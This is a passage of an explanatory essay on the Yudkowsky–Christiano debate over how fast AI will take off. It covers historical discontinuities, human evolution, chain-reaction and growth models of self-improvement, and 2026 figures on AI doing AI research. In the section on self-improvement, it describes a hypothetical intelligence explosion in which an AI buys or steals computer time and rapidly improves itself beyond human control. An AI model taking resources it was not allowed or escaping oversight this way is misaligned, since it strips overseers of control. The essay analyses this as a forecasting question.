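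Christiano counted two advances in crowded fields, the transformer and AlphaFold, as evidence against his view. He had said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computation, and Yudkowsky asked about the transformer. Christiano looked up the translation results in the original paper and took them to show a saving in computation of about 100 times for English to German and about 10 times for English to French. He still expected such gains to get smaller, and said that a tenfold gain on translation by DeepMind over Google's other AI laboratory in the following year would count significantly against his view.

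Yudkowsky also asked how the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its processors at ten times their cost, as Christiano believed it did, if competition erodes every lead. Christiano replied that Nvidia had historically sold too few chips outside gaming to make its lead worth challenging, and he predicted that the markup would shrink as the stakes grew. He admitted that he had moved most of his Nvidia investment into other semiconductor companies the year before and had lost that bet, since they rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%.

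### What would have surprised him

In the comments under the log, Christiano said how large a return on research would count against his view. If people had been spending $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits went from nothing to $1 billion a year, he would not be very surprised. He thought the "crazy part" of Yudkowsky's story was spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year, let alone spending $100 million and taking over the world. In the log, he had allowed that research might return ten times its cost in a case picked because it had gone well.

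The limiting ratio of new revenue to research spending depends on scale. Christiano would also be surprised if an industry that spent $10 trillion a year on research went from $1 trillion to $10 trillion of revenue in one year while the rest of the economy grew normally, even though the new revenue would be no larger than the research budget. At that scale, a worse version of the technology would have been worth so much that somebody should have sold it earlier.

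This standard is clear, but it could not test much in 2021. Christiano said that none of the deep learning laboratories was close to breaking even, so his claim that investors would already have filled every important niche did not yet apply. Yudkowsky regretted that the view could not yet be falsified, since he thought the world might end before the laboratories broke even.

### How often has technology jumped?

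Christiano's belief that jumps are uncommon is partly a claim about history, and AI Impacts had searched for historical examples. Its researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, from searches and from other people. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then chose measures for which they could find data and looked for jumps of at least ten years' progress, classing those of at least a hundred years' progress as large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that the old trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

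AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes individually.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century |
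| *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 | Never filled its holds and lost money |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Worked for about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Followed years of failed attempts and weak support |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Inaccurate, with a small payload |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes had been getting faster for years but lacked the range |
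| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | Followed a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | New physics and a huge rise in funding |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Any ballistic missile with that range must be very fast |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Came a year after a related material opened the field |

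Several of these fit Christiano's distinction between useful things and features. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but nobody needed it. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a long letter sooner. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but its main purpose was to frighten Parisians.

Nuclear weapons are the best example for Yudkowsky's view. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight, and the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before, and Christiano also expects jumps when spending rises that much. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the bombs gave more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives.

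The survey found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. This is a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain them. *a prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to show a big discontinuity. If a third of those held up under closer study, as the post assumes, 4 in 50 would have a large and robust one. Even this 8% may be too high, according to the discussion there, because AI Impacts had put its own candidates through several rounds of screening.

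These percentages also don't directly apply to the question in the debate, because they give the chance that a trend jumps at some point in the period studied, which was sometimes centuries long. The chance that any particular new record is a jump is far lower, about 1.4% for the large and robust kind in AI Impacts' data. Forecasting AGI requires a third figure, the chance of a jump at the one step that matters most.

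Measuring jumps in years of progress is also a problem. AI was improving so fast that a five-year jump could be decisive, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. AlexNet changed the direction of the whole field, yet it did not register as a ten-year discontinuity against the previous two years of competition results. So a low rate of hundred-year jumps is only mildly reassuring about AI.

### What the Wright Flyer is an example of

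Rob Bensinger doubted that the survey bore on the question. He didn't see how data on the lengths of bridges could show whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that reasons like a scientist on modest hardware. Carl Shulman replied that the survey covers many ideas that people have already explored, including some in computer science. He said it suggests that progress is rarely so concentrated in single ideas that the efforts of thousands of contributors fail to average out. He added that a sudden leap in algorithms just as AI began to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle".

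Yudkowsky thought this way of reasoning would have failed anyone watching the Wright brothers. He said, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." Historians can later fit the flight into a long story about travel, but he doubted that people at the time could have used that story to predict it.

Ajeya Cotra answered that Christiano's view is consistent with the Flyer. It predicts smooth progress in things that many people are paying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and in 1903 hardly anyone was paying to improve the height of powered flights. It also predicts a long delay and a lot of investment between the first flight and any large effect on travel.

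The figures support Grace. Flight appeared suddenly, but its effect on travel was gradual. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which Grace notes was roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But early planes flew only a few hundred feet, and the first non-stop crossing came in 1919.

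The same delay need not hold for AGI. Bensinger pointed out that a prototype's crudeness depends on its physics, and the first atomic bombs were already devastating. Cotra replied that, on Christiano's view, the Kitty Hawk moment for transformative AI had already happened and, like the original, had not been a huge deal at the time. Yudkowsky thought that moment was still to come. He expected AGI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps as many as four.

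## Does the evolution of humans show that such a core exists?

Human evolution was Yudkowsky's best evidence for a core of generality, because humans were the only creatures he thought had clearly reached one. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six to seven million years ago, and natural selection works by adding genes, "and not too many of them", as he wrote in the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano. He argued that this was too little change to produce a separate talent for each subject needed to build a nuclear plant, so a few changes to an ape brain must have made humans capable of all of them. Yudkowsky concluded that among the possible designs for a mind there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". If evolution could reach such a place without foresight, AI researchers might too.

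He also cited chimpanzees as evidence against the idea that a nearly complete technology has a nearly complete effect. He estimated that they have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Driving seems to need mostly vision and a sense of space, which other primates have, so he asked where one could find another primate that drives with only ten times the human accident rate.

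### Evolution was not trying to produce engineers

Christiano had answered this argument in his 2018 essay. He argued that chimpanzees can do almost no economically useful work because evolution never selected them for it, only for leaving descendants in a forest. Humans outperform chimpanzees by a much smaller margin at the things chimpanzees evolved to do than at making technology. A trait that isn't being selected for can change suddenly while the selected trait changes smoothly, and selection can shift quickly towards a new skill when an animal's way of life changes. AI developers, by contrast, will be aiming for usefulness the whole time.

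He added that if his story about evolution was plausible to begin with, the human case could not be strong evidence that intelligence is unlike other technologies. Let *p* be the chance that evolution would produce such a leap even if intelligence improves smoothly with better design. If intelligence instead improves in jumps, the chance of a leap is at most 1, so seeing the leap can multiply the odds in favour of jumps by at most 1/*p*. For someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, a *p* of one half raises the odds to at most 1 to 2, which is 33%. If *p* is one in twenty, the odds can rise to 5 to 1, or 83%.

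Yudkowsky replied that a theory invented to explain away the few awkward facts available often deserves a low prior probability. He also called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, in which evolution was doing one thing and engineers will do another, so perhaps the result will be smooth this time. He wanted a model that explained the human leap in detail and then showed why the same factors, arranged differently, would produce gradual progress in AI. Without such a model, he thought, the leap still shows which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

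I think Yudkowsky is right that what evolution selects for doesn't affect which designs are possible, but it strongly affects which designs appear and how long they last. A mind one tenth as useful as a human's might have been possible, but natural selection would not have favored it.

Evolution did make some intermediate minds. *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky called "a slightly worse human", had a brain larger than a chimpanzee's but smaller than ours, and lasted for well over a million years. It made stone tools and spread across much of Africa and Asia, but it didn't transform either continent. Christiano would expect such a long-lived precursor, but it had very little of modern humans' effect on the world, as Yudkowsky would expect.

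### Is the human brain a bigger ape brain?

The hominid argument also depends on what changed in the brain. In a discussion with Christiano on 21 September, Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would conclude if the difference between chimpanzee and human brains were mostly size. He said that would be "a pretty different world", and that he would find intelligence less alarming if evolution had merely added more of the same brain and this had predictably produced more intelligence.

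Christiano then said that he did think it was mostly size, or the number of neurons, especially in the cortex. Yudkowsky had found this view so odd that he had refused to attribute it to Christiano until Christiano stated it himself. If a bigger brain reliably produced more intelligence, Yudkowsky argued, some other large animal should have become generally intelligent first. An elephant's brain weighs three to four times as much as a human's, and extra brain tissue would increase an elephant's food needs by a smaller proportion. Large dinosaurs could have supported extra brain tissue too. Since neither became generally intelligent, he concluded that they must have lacked something in the way their brains worked. In his view, evolution had to find better algorithms before a bigger brain was worth the extra food it required.

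Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses (connections between neurons) than humans, and Christiano said that elephants' brains are big mostly because they run big bodies. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky's reasoning proved too much, because it would imply that primates should have evolved brains as efficient as those of birds, which can be clever with small brains. Primates didn't, so evolution evidently doesn't produce every trait an animal could support.

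Neuron counts mostly support Christiano here. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. She argued that this is roughly what an ordinary primate brain would have if it were enlarged to human size. She estimated that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), she and her colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, but nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, so by cortical neuron count the elephant is not evidence against Christiano's view.

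The long-finned pilot whale may have more than twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a human. Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated the whale's total at about 37 billion. If that is right, having many cortical neurons is not enough for human-level general intelligence without the right arrangement, or without hands and a use for them.

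Yudkowsky's other anatomical evidence was that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had grown twice as fast as the rest of the brain. Researchers disagree about this. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (Gabi et al., 2016) reports that the prefrontal cortex holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue et al., 2018) reports that its share by volume is larger in humans than in chimpanzees.

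Yudkowsky's concession during the exchange matters more than any of these counts. He said natural selection is smooth enough that 95% of what made hominid brains better than dinosaur brains should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Christiano pressed the point, arguing that chimpanzees are already about as clever as any other nonhuman animal and that primate brain size had been growing unusually fast for a long time. It would be a strange coincidence, he argued, if the special ingredient had arrived only after the human line split off.

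Cotra raised the difficulty in a later conversation. She had understood Yudkowsky to be claiming a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans, but he now seemed to place most of the innovation earlier and to be open to brain size as the explanation for the rest. She asked whether this should make him more open to AGI arriving through slow, incremental work on existing methods. He answered that a large jump in effect doesn't require new ingredients, just as the first machine to fly doesn't have to be made of new materials.

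That answer still allows a sudden effect, but it changes what the hominid argument supports. If the human leap came from enlarging a design that already worked, the nearest equivalent in AI is a lab training a much bigger version of a known system. Shulman thought the history of human brains gave no strong evidence of a fundamental software innovation, because more hardware and a gradual increase in selection for thinking, communication and culture could also explain it.

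### Cheetahs and the pile of G

Yudkowsky returned to evolution on 4 November, after he and Christiano had failed to find a prediction to bet on. He suggested disagreeing about the past instead, since it was at least concrete. In the log of their discussion, he asked whether the rise of humans didn't look, on the surface, more like his account of AI than Christiano's, since one "corporation" had won the whole race with no competitors. Christiano preferred to say that the competitors were tens of millions of years behind, but he agreed that evolution looked more like Yudkowsky's world in how complete the victory was. He didn't think this carried over to AI because companies, unlike species, can raise money, hire thousands of people and buy more computers, and large coalitions usually beat small ones.

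Yudkowsky then described intelligence as a product, G, that brains make. A small amount of G is worth little. Using it to travel faster than a cheetah takes an enormous amount, and humans still had not done so a thousand years ago. An investor interested only in speed would have put money into the proven technology of muscles and tendons, and if she wanted to copy another species, she would have copied falcons.

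The cheetahs stand for profitable but narrow machines such as factory robots. Yudkowsky argued that even an intelligent investor, who can copy competitors and recognize a safe return, might neglect the line of research leading to AGI until very late. In the story, humans start to outrun cheetahs by building vehicles only shortly before they take over everything. If the story is applied literally to AI, that gap might be an hour, though he said this was not his median estimate.

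After some confusion, Christiano thought the missing piece was that, in the real world, people are designing the robots. He wanted to know when AI would start to replace those people, which could happen long before an AI was itself the best robot. Evolution has no equivalent of this step. Early humans, with their half-developed intelligence, could not help natural selection design better cheetahs or better humans. But companies would pay a great deal for a mediocre general AI's help with research as soon as it was available.

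Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to replace humans at designing robots meant that "the world is about to end or has already ended". Christiano expected mediocre versions of such an AI to do part of the job years earlier. The cheetah story shows that general ability can go unrewarded for a long time when nobody can use it in small amounts. It can't settle the disagreement, because it leaves out the customers whose behaviour is in dispute.

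They then found a disagreement neither had expected. Christiano thought building a brain for research is much like building one to control a body, so progress on one should help with the other. He claimed that human brains are far better than other animals' at both. He said an elephant with a human brain adapted to run its body would beat an ordinary elephant, even without tools. Yudkowsky found this "a strange viewpoint". He thought people beat large animals because they have weapons, which come late and need a lot of G.

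Christiano admitted that he didn't know much about animal motor control and could change his mind. He said that if he was wrong, it would be a clear way in which the world was more like Yudkowsky's picture of it, though not enough on its own to persuade him of fast takeoff. Neither of them offered an experiment.

The next day Yudkowsky summarized his view for Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the discussion. In this view, somebody adds a missing gear and "things start to happen, maybe slowly-by-my-standards at first", while humans are still pushing progress along, until the gains begin to accumulate quickly. He contrasted this with turning a dial up by 50% and getting everything 50% faster.

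### Apes, toddlers and inherited knowledge

A rival explanation attributes much of human ability to culture rather than to the individual brain. Humans learn from one another so well that each generation can start from what the last one knew. In that case, the gap between a chimpanzee and a nuclear engineer reflects several thousand years of accumulated knowledge as well as the difference between their brains.

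The most direct comparison with apes uses small children, who have not yet learned most of what earlier generations passed down. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, gave the same large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on problems about space, quantities and causes. On tests of social learning, communication and understanding others' intentions, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. This counts against the idea that human brains are better at everything from the start. But toddlers are still developing, and the children had human testers, which may have helped them on the social tests.

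Dean and colleagues (2012) looked for accumulation itself in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*. They gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. After about 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it, in much less time. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards, and those who did so more got further.

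The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a general theory on results like these in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant the local people also ate, but did not know how to prepare it safely. They had the same general intelligence as other humans and a strong incentive to use it, but it couldn't replace knowledge that a community had built up over generations.

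A simple model shows how accumulation could produce a leap. Suppose that each generation discovers 10 useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, the total settles at 20. At 90% the total settles at 100, and at 99% it settles at 1,000. An increase of nine percentage points in the share passed on, from 90% to 99%, therefore makes the total ten times as large.

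This explanation partly supports Yudkowsky, since a modest change in the brain produces an enormous change in what the species can do. He had also accepted that writing and science multiplied human abilities without new brains. But the explanation weakens his inference to a compact core of reasoning, because the leap may have come from better copying. It could also mean that AI has already had its version of this leap, since a language model trained on much of what people have written gets from the start thousands of years of knowledge that human ancestors had to accumulate slowly.

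But culture doesn't explain everything. Somebody had to invent the techniques, and no chimpanzee raised among people has learned physics. The ability to absorb a whole culture is itself very general.

### Why do people differ so much?

Yudkowsky also thought that gradualism predicts too little variation between people. Human brains have nearly the same design, so if small differences in design lead to small differences in results, the best scientists should be only slightly more productive than ordinary ones. But a few people make discoveries that thousands of trained colleagues miss.

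Brain size explains little of the difference in intelligence between people. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, which means that volume accounts for about 6% of the variation. Brain size may still explain most of the gap between species.

People have long used the same observation to argue that if the range from the dullest person to the cleverest is narrow, AI should cross it quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* examines Yudkowsky's view that humans occupy a very narrow band on the scale of cognitive performance. It proposes measuring the distance between levels by how hard it is to build a machine at each one, which need not match how similar two brains look. By that measure, the band can be wide. Shulman observed that in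 many areas where people had kept working, AI had taken decades to cross the range of human competence.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* offers a different explanation for the variation in human intelligence. Everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations. Selection removes them while new ones appear, and the balance could produce a wide spread of intelligence no matter how hard it was to improve the basic design. If one car is slower than another because several of its parts are loose, we learn little from the difference about how soon engineers will build a faster model.

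This is a good reply to anyone who infers rapid AI progress from human differences, provided that harmful mutations cause much of the variation. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's narrower point that a precursor can have nearly all of the technology and still not work, as a car with one loose part may go nowhere. But large differences in achievement also have a social cause. The first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and the colleague who would have made it six months later gets almost none. A small difference in ability can therefore produce a thousandfold difference in fame or income, so such differences are poor evidence about how minds work.

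### What engineers might find first

Human evolution does show that general intelligence is physically possible. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and evolution reached it without foresight, through a series of animals that could each survive. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky allowed that engineers might start with some other kind of mind, which might even last a few years, but added that this would not make humans any less possible. His opponents could accept all of this, but they doubted that engineers would find the human kind of design before finding something weaker but very valuable.

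Evolution is a poor guide to the order in which machines will gain abilities. Human ancestors handled objects and lived in groups for millions of years before anyone could write, while language models began with writing. Evolution also kept only traits that helped animals reproduce, whereas a company can sell a system that only drafts letters. Both differences make a long period of partial generality more likely for machines than it was for apes.

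Other differences favour Yudkowsky. Hominid brains took millions of years to triple in size, partly because a bigger head makes birth more dangerous and a bigger brain needs more food. A company with enough money can add computing power much faster. If someone found a design that worked like the human brain, nothing in human evolution suggests that the next stage would be slow.

Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent might be "genuinely different" from hominid evolution, but warned against treating imagined consequences of that difference as known. His own forecast needs the same caution. Evolution produced a general mind without first producing many half-general ones, but there was no market in which half-general minds could be profitable.

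## Does self-improvement have a threshold, like a chain reaction?

An AI that can do research can help build its successor, whereas early humans had no way to redesign their own brains. In his 2018 essay, Christiano treated self-improvement as one more ability that would grow by degrees, so that AI would be mediocre at it before being great at it. Yudkowsky responded to that sentence on 14 September with "Oh, come on." He pointed to nuclear piles, which behave completely differently with a multiplication factor of 1.001 than with one of 0.999.

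### Just below and just above 1

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. The textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the multiplication factor, *k*, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dwindles if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky compares the neutrons to improvements to an AI, with *k* as the average number of further improvements that each one leads to.

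After *n* generations, the reaction's level is its starting level multiplied by *k* to the power *n*. If *k* is 0.999, about 37% of the starting level remains after 1,000 generations. If *k* is 1.001, the reaction has grown to about 2.7 times that level. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk and the second has grown, each by a factor of about 22,000. So a tiny difference in *k* does decide the final outcome, as Yudkowsky said.

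But it doesn't make the outcome sudden. When *k* is 1.001, the reaction needs almost 700 generations to double. That takes almost seven centuries if a generation lasts a year, or less than twelve hours if it lasts a minute. Whether anyone has time to respond depends on how long a generation lasts and how far *k* rises above 1.

Yudkowsky knew this well, having worked through a real case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which described the first nuclear pile. Enrico Fermi's team started the pile in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, come from the fission itself, and on those alone *k* was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given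 a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the pile's roughly fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Fermi was safe because he understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Someone who only extended the graph of past neutron levels, or kept adding bricks to see what happened, could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky thought people understood how AI improves far less well than Fermi understood his pile, so nobody could calculate when AI would pass the threshold.

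He described three possible outcomes. In the first, *k* stays below 1 because improvements get exponentially harder to find. An AI that puts a million units of work into improving itself might gain 6 units (the base-10 logarithm of a million), and reinvesting those 6 would add practically nothing. In the second, *k* is slightly above 1, as it roughly has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth as it takes over more of the work. He attributed this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the description.

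The third outcome is the explosion. An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on computers that already exist, and quickly puts its gains into further improvements. These improvements are like prompt neutrons because the AI can make them without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time the quick improvements run out, the AI is clever enough to design better hardware by methods that humans don't have.

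Yudkowsky added that he did not mean the pile as an argument by analogy. Uranium is not intelligent, and it does not resist being controlled. The comparison shows that a smooth change in design can lead from one outcome to a very different one, but not which outcome AI will have.

### What a pile does before it goes critical

The same pile also offers some support for Christiano's view. Fermi's team pulled out the control rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then leveled off. A pile always contains a few fresh neutrons from atoms that split on their own. Each starts a short chain of fissions, and the chains get longer as *k* approaches 1. On average, one fresh neutron produces 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself.

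Improvements made by human researchers correspond to the fresh neutrons. Suppose humans make 100 improvements a year, and each improvement lets AI find *k* more. If *k* is 0.5, the total settles at 200 a year. At 0.9 it settles at 1,000, and at 0.99 at 10,000, although that last rise takes hundreds of generations. In this model, AI doubles the pace of progress when *k* is only halfway to the threshold, even though all progress would soon stop without the human researchers.

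So a chain reaction can have a sharp threshold and still give plenty of warning if *k* rises slowly. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on *k* jumping. If a missing ingredient raises *k* from almost nothing to well above 1 in a single project, people will see the intermediate stage only very briefly or not at all.

He expected the intermediate stage to be short because humans took only about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to being just able to build AI. He thought the equivalent step for AI, from mediocre to great self-improvement, would take a month, or possibly an hour. But converting 10,000 years to a month depends on measuring the period against the pace of evolution. The period is long when measured in human generations, since some 400 of them passed while people were inventing writing and science.

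### Twice as fast, then twice as fast again

Christiano also expected a very fast ending. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Doubling the pace of research again might then take six months, the next doubling three months, and so on. If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, the remaining time is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which is never more than 12 months however many doublings there are.

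| Months after AI first doubles the pace | Pace of research, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 6 | 4 times |
| 9 | 8 times |
| 10.5 | 16 times |
| 11.25 | 32 times |

The tenth doubling in this series takes under nine hours. Someone who saw only that stage would find it hard to distinguish this scenario from Yudkowsky's. The difference is that by then research has been at least twice as fast as before for nearly a year, and had been speeding up for some time before that.

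Yudkowsky asked what would count as the first doubling. He suggested a case in which an older kind of AI lays out a chip, and researchers using that chip write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano replied that the entire field would have to move twice as fast. When Yudkowsky asked whether this included the journal editors, Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, including the effect of any real bottlenecks. He accepted that if human gatekeepers always limited the pace, the doubling would never come and he would have been wrong.

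In economists' equation for this kind of growth, AI's ability or output, *A*, improves at a rate *cA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *c* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly AI's present level speeds up its own improvement. When *r* is 1, each doubling of *A* takes as long as the last. When *r* is below 1, the doublings take longer and longer, and when it is above 1, they get shorter and *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Christiano's halving series has an *r* of 2.

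*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a standard model of research to explain where a value of *r* might come from. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this effect by an exponent λ, which is at most 1. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent for this effect is β, which is above 0. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *A* is how efficiently it uses them, then *r* is 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β.

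Christiano's round numbers are optimistic about the speed of the feedback, because an *r* of exactly 2 would need perfect teamwork and ideas that never get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. Starting from a six-month doubling, the whole series then lasts nearly four years instead of one. If β were 0.8, *r* would be 0.9 and each doubling would take longer than the last. So this model also has a threshold, at the point where λ equals β, but a system just above it accelerates only slowly.

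No real quantity becomes infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also points out that the time people or machines need to design, train and test each new system would probably keep growth finite. However large the improvements become, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A narrow class of growth is always faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

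A minimum generation time would not make the process safe, however. If no doubling in Christiano's series could take less than a week, progress would reach 64 times the human pace after about eleven and a half months. The pace would then double every week, increasing another thousandfold in ten weeks.

### When would AI overtake the researchers?

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept an explosive ending, so they disagreed about what would come just before it. Christiano called the point where AI overtakes human researchers the crossover point, and he thought AI would be about as fast as they were when it got there. He expected AI's contribution to reach a quarter of the human contribution, then half, and then equal it. He guessed that around that time, AI's impact would take something like a year to double again, not a few weeks.

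He couldn't see why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He compared that view to predicting that human culture would be infinitely fast when it overtook biological evolution. The more obvious prediction was that culture would overtake evolution as soon as it was just as fast.

Yudkowsky asked when in the history of hominids their intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He didn't accept that the speed of AI progress could be measured, since he didn't know what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested the amount of computation that a fixed task requires, which falls as methods improve. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be cool to measure but doubted its relevance. He pictured the approach to AGI as a world of "weird prototypes". It wouldn't surprise him if one of them was powerful but nobody had used it for AI research, because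 its earlier versions were no good at it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a precise disagreement a week later, while talking with Cotra. Christiano proposed asking how long any given AI would take to improve itself to overwhelming power without human help. He guessed from the rate of progress in hardware and software that this time would halve each year. Yudkowsky readily agreed that an AI that needed two years would come before one that needed two hours, but they disagreed about whether the gap between the two AIs would be more than two years.

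With Christiano's yearly halving, getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, or thirteen years. The two-year system would have finished its work about eleven years before anyone could build the two-hour one. For the two-hour system to finish first, the time would have to halve about every eight weeks or skip most of the values in between.

Yudkowsky expected it to skip them. He didn't think GPT-3 would ever improve itself to that point, even with a billion times longer to think. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just go on writing web pages, but he thought the question made sense once an AI had even a modest level of ability. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time to drop from infinity to some finite number, which Yudkowsky expected to be small and Christiano expected to be large but keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

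The core of generality would also matter most here. A system without it might never get far by itself, while one with it might start with a time to takeoff of two hours. But Christiano had another reason to expect earlier signs, because he thought humans and AI working together would make faster progress than AI alone. An AI that could never run a research programme could still take over the parts it was good at. So even if GPT-3's successors had an infinite time to takeoff, they could speed up the people building something better.

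Christiano described a fast version of his own view that he found coherent but unlikely. In it, AI research by machines replaces research by people, neither helps the other, and earlier AI has no effect on the physical economy. AI output doubles every year while humans drive the improvement. Once AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. The software would finish improving before factories and power stations had time to respond.

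### Holding AI back and then letting go

Christiano made one clear exception to his forecast. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started doing so.

His own series shows why. Suppose a law keeps AI out of AI research, but human researchers go on improving AI for other purposes until it could make research eight times faster. On the day the law lapses, research jumps from the human pace to eight times that pace. The next doubling takes about six weeks, and the whole remaining series takes three months. Research skips the period at two to eight times the human pace, which ordinarily lasts nine months.

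This matters for policy because people are now proposing such limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions bans on certain kinds of self-improvement, mandatory pauses at set capability levels, and caps on how much capability may rise in a month. A monthly cap slows the growth in capability that could later cause the jump, but a ban only on using AI in research lets people keep raising capability themselves, so the possible jump gets larger for as long as the ban holds.

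The exception also lets Yudkowsky reach his conclusion without assuming a core. He often argued that institutions refuse useful technology for years. If AI companies had behaved like drug regulators, Christiano's model would have predicted roughly what Yudkowsky expected, so the companies' behaviour is part of the evidence.

### Who does the research in 2026?

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky said that AI doing *all* the AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world, though he didn't want to commit to that before he understood what the phrase meant. Christiano answered that AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. By 2026 AI companies were using their own systems for AI research and publishing figures on how much of the work those systems did.

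Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only part of research. If a team spends 30% of its time writing code and AI reduces that time to zero, the team works about 1.4 times as fast. Eliminating coding time would double the team's pace only if coding had taken up half its time. AI also makes code easier to produce, so some of the 80% may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

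In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure closer to Christiano's forecast in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, people still supervise the work that Claude "leads". Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings, so both the 26% figure and the size of the increase depend partly on how Claude rated itself.

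The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

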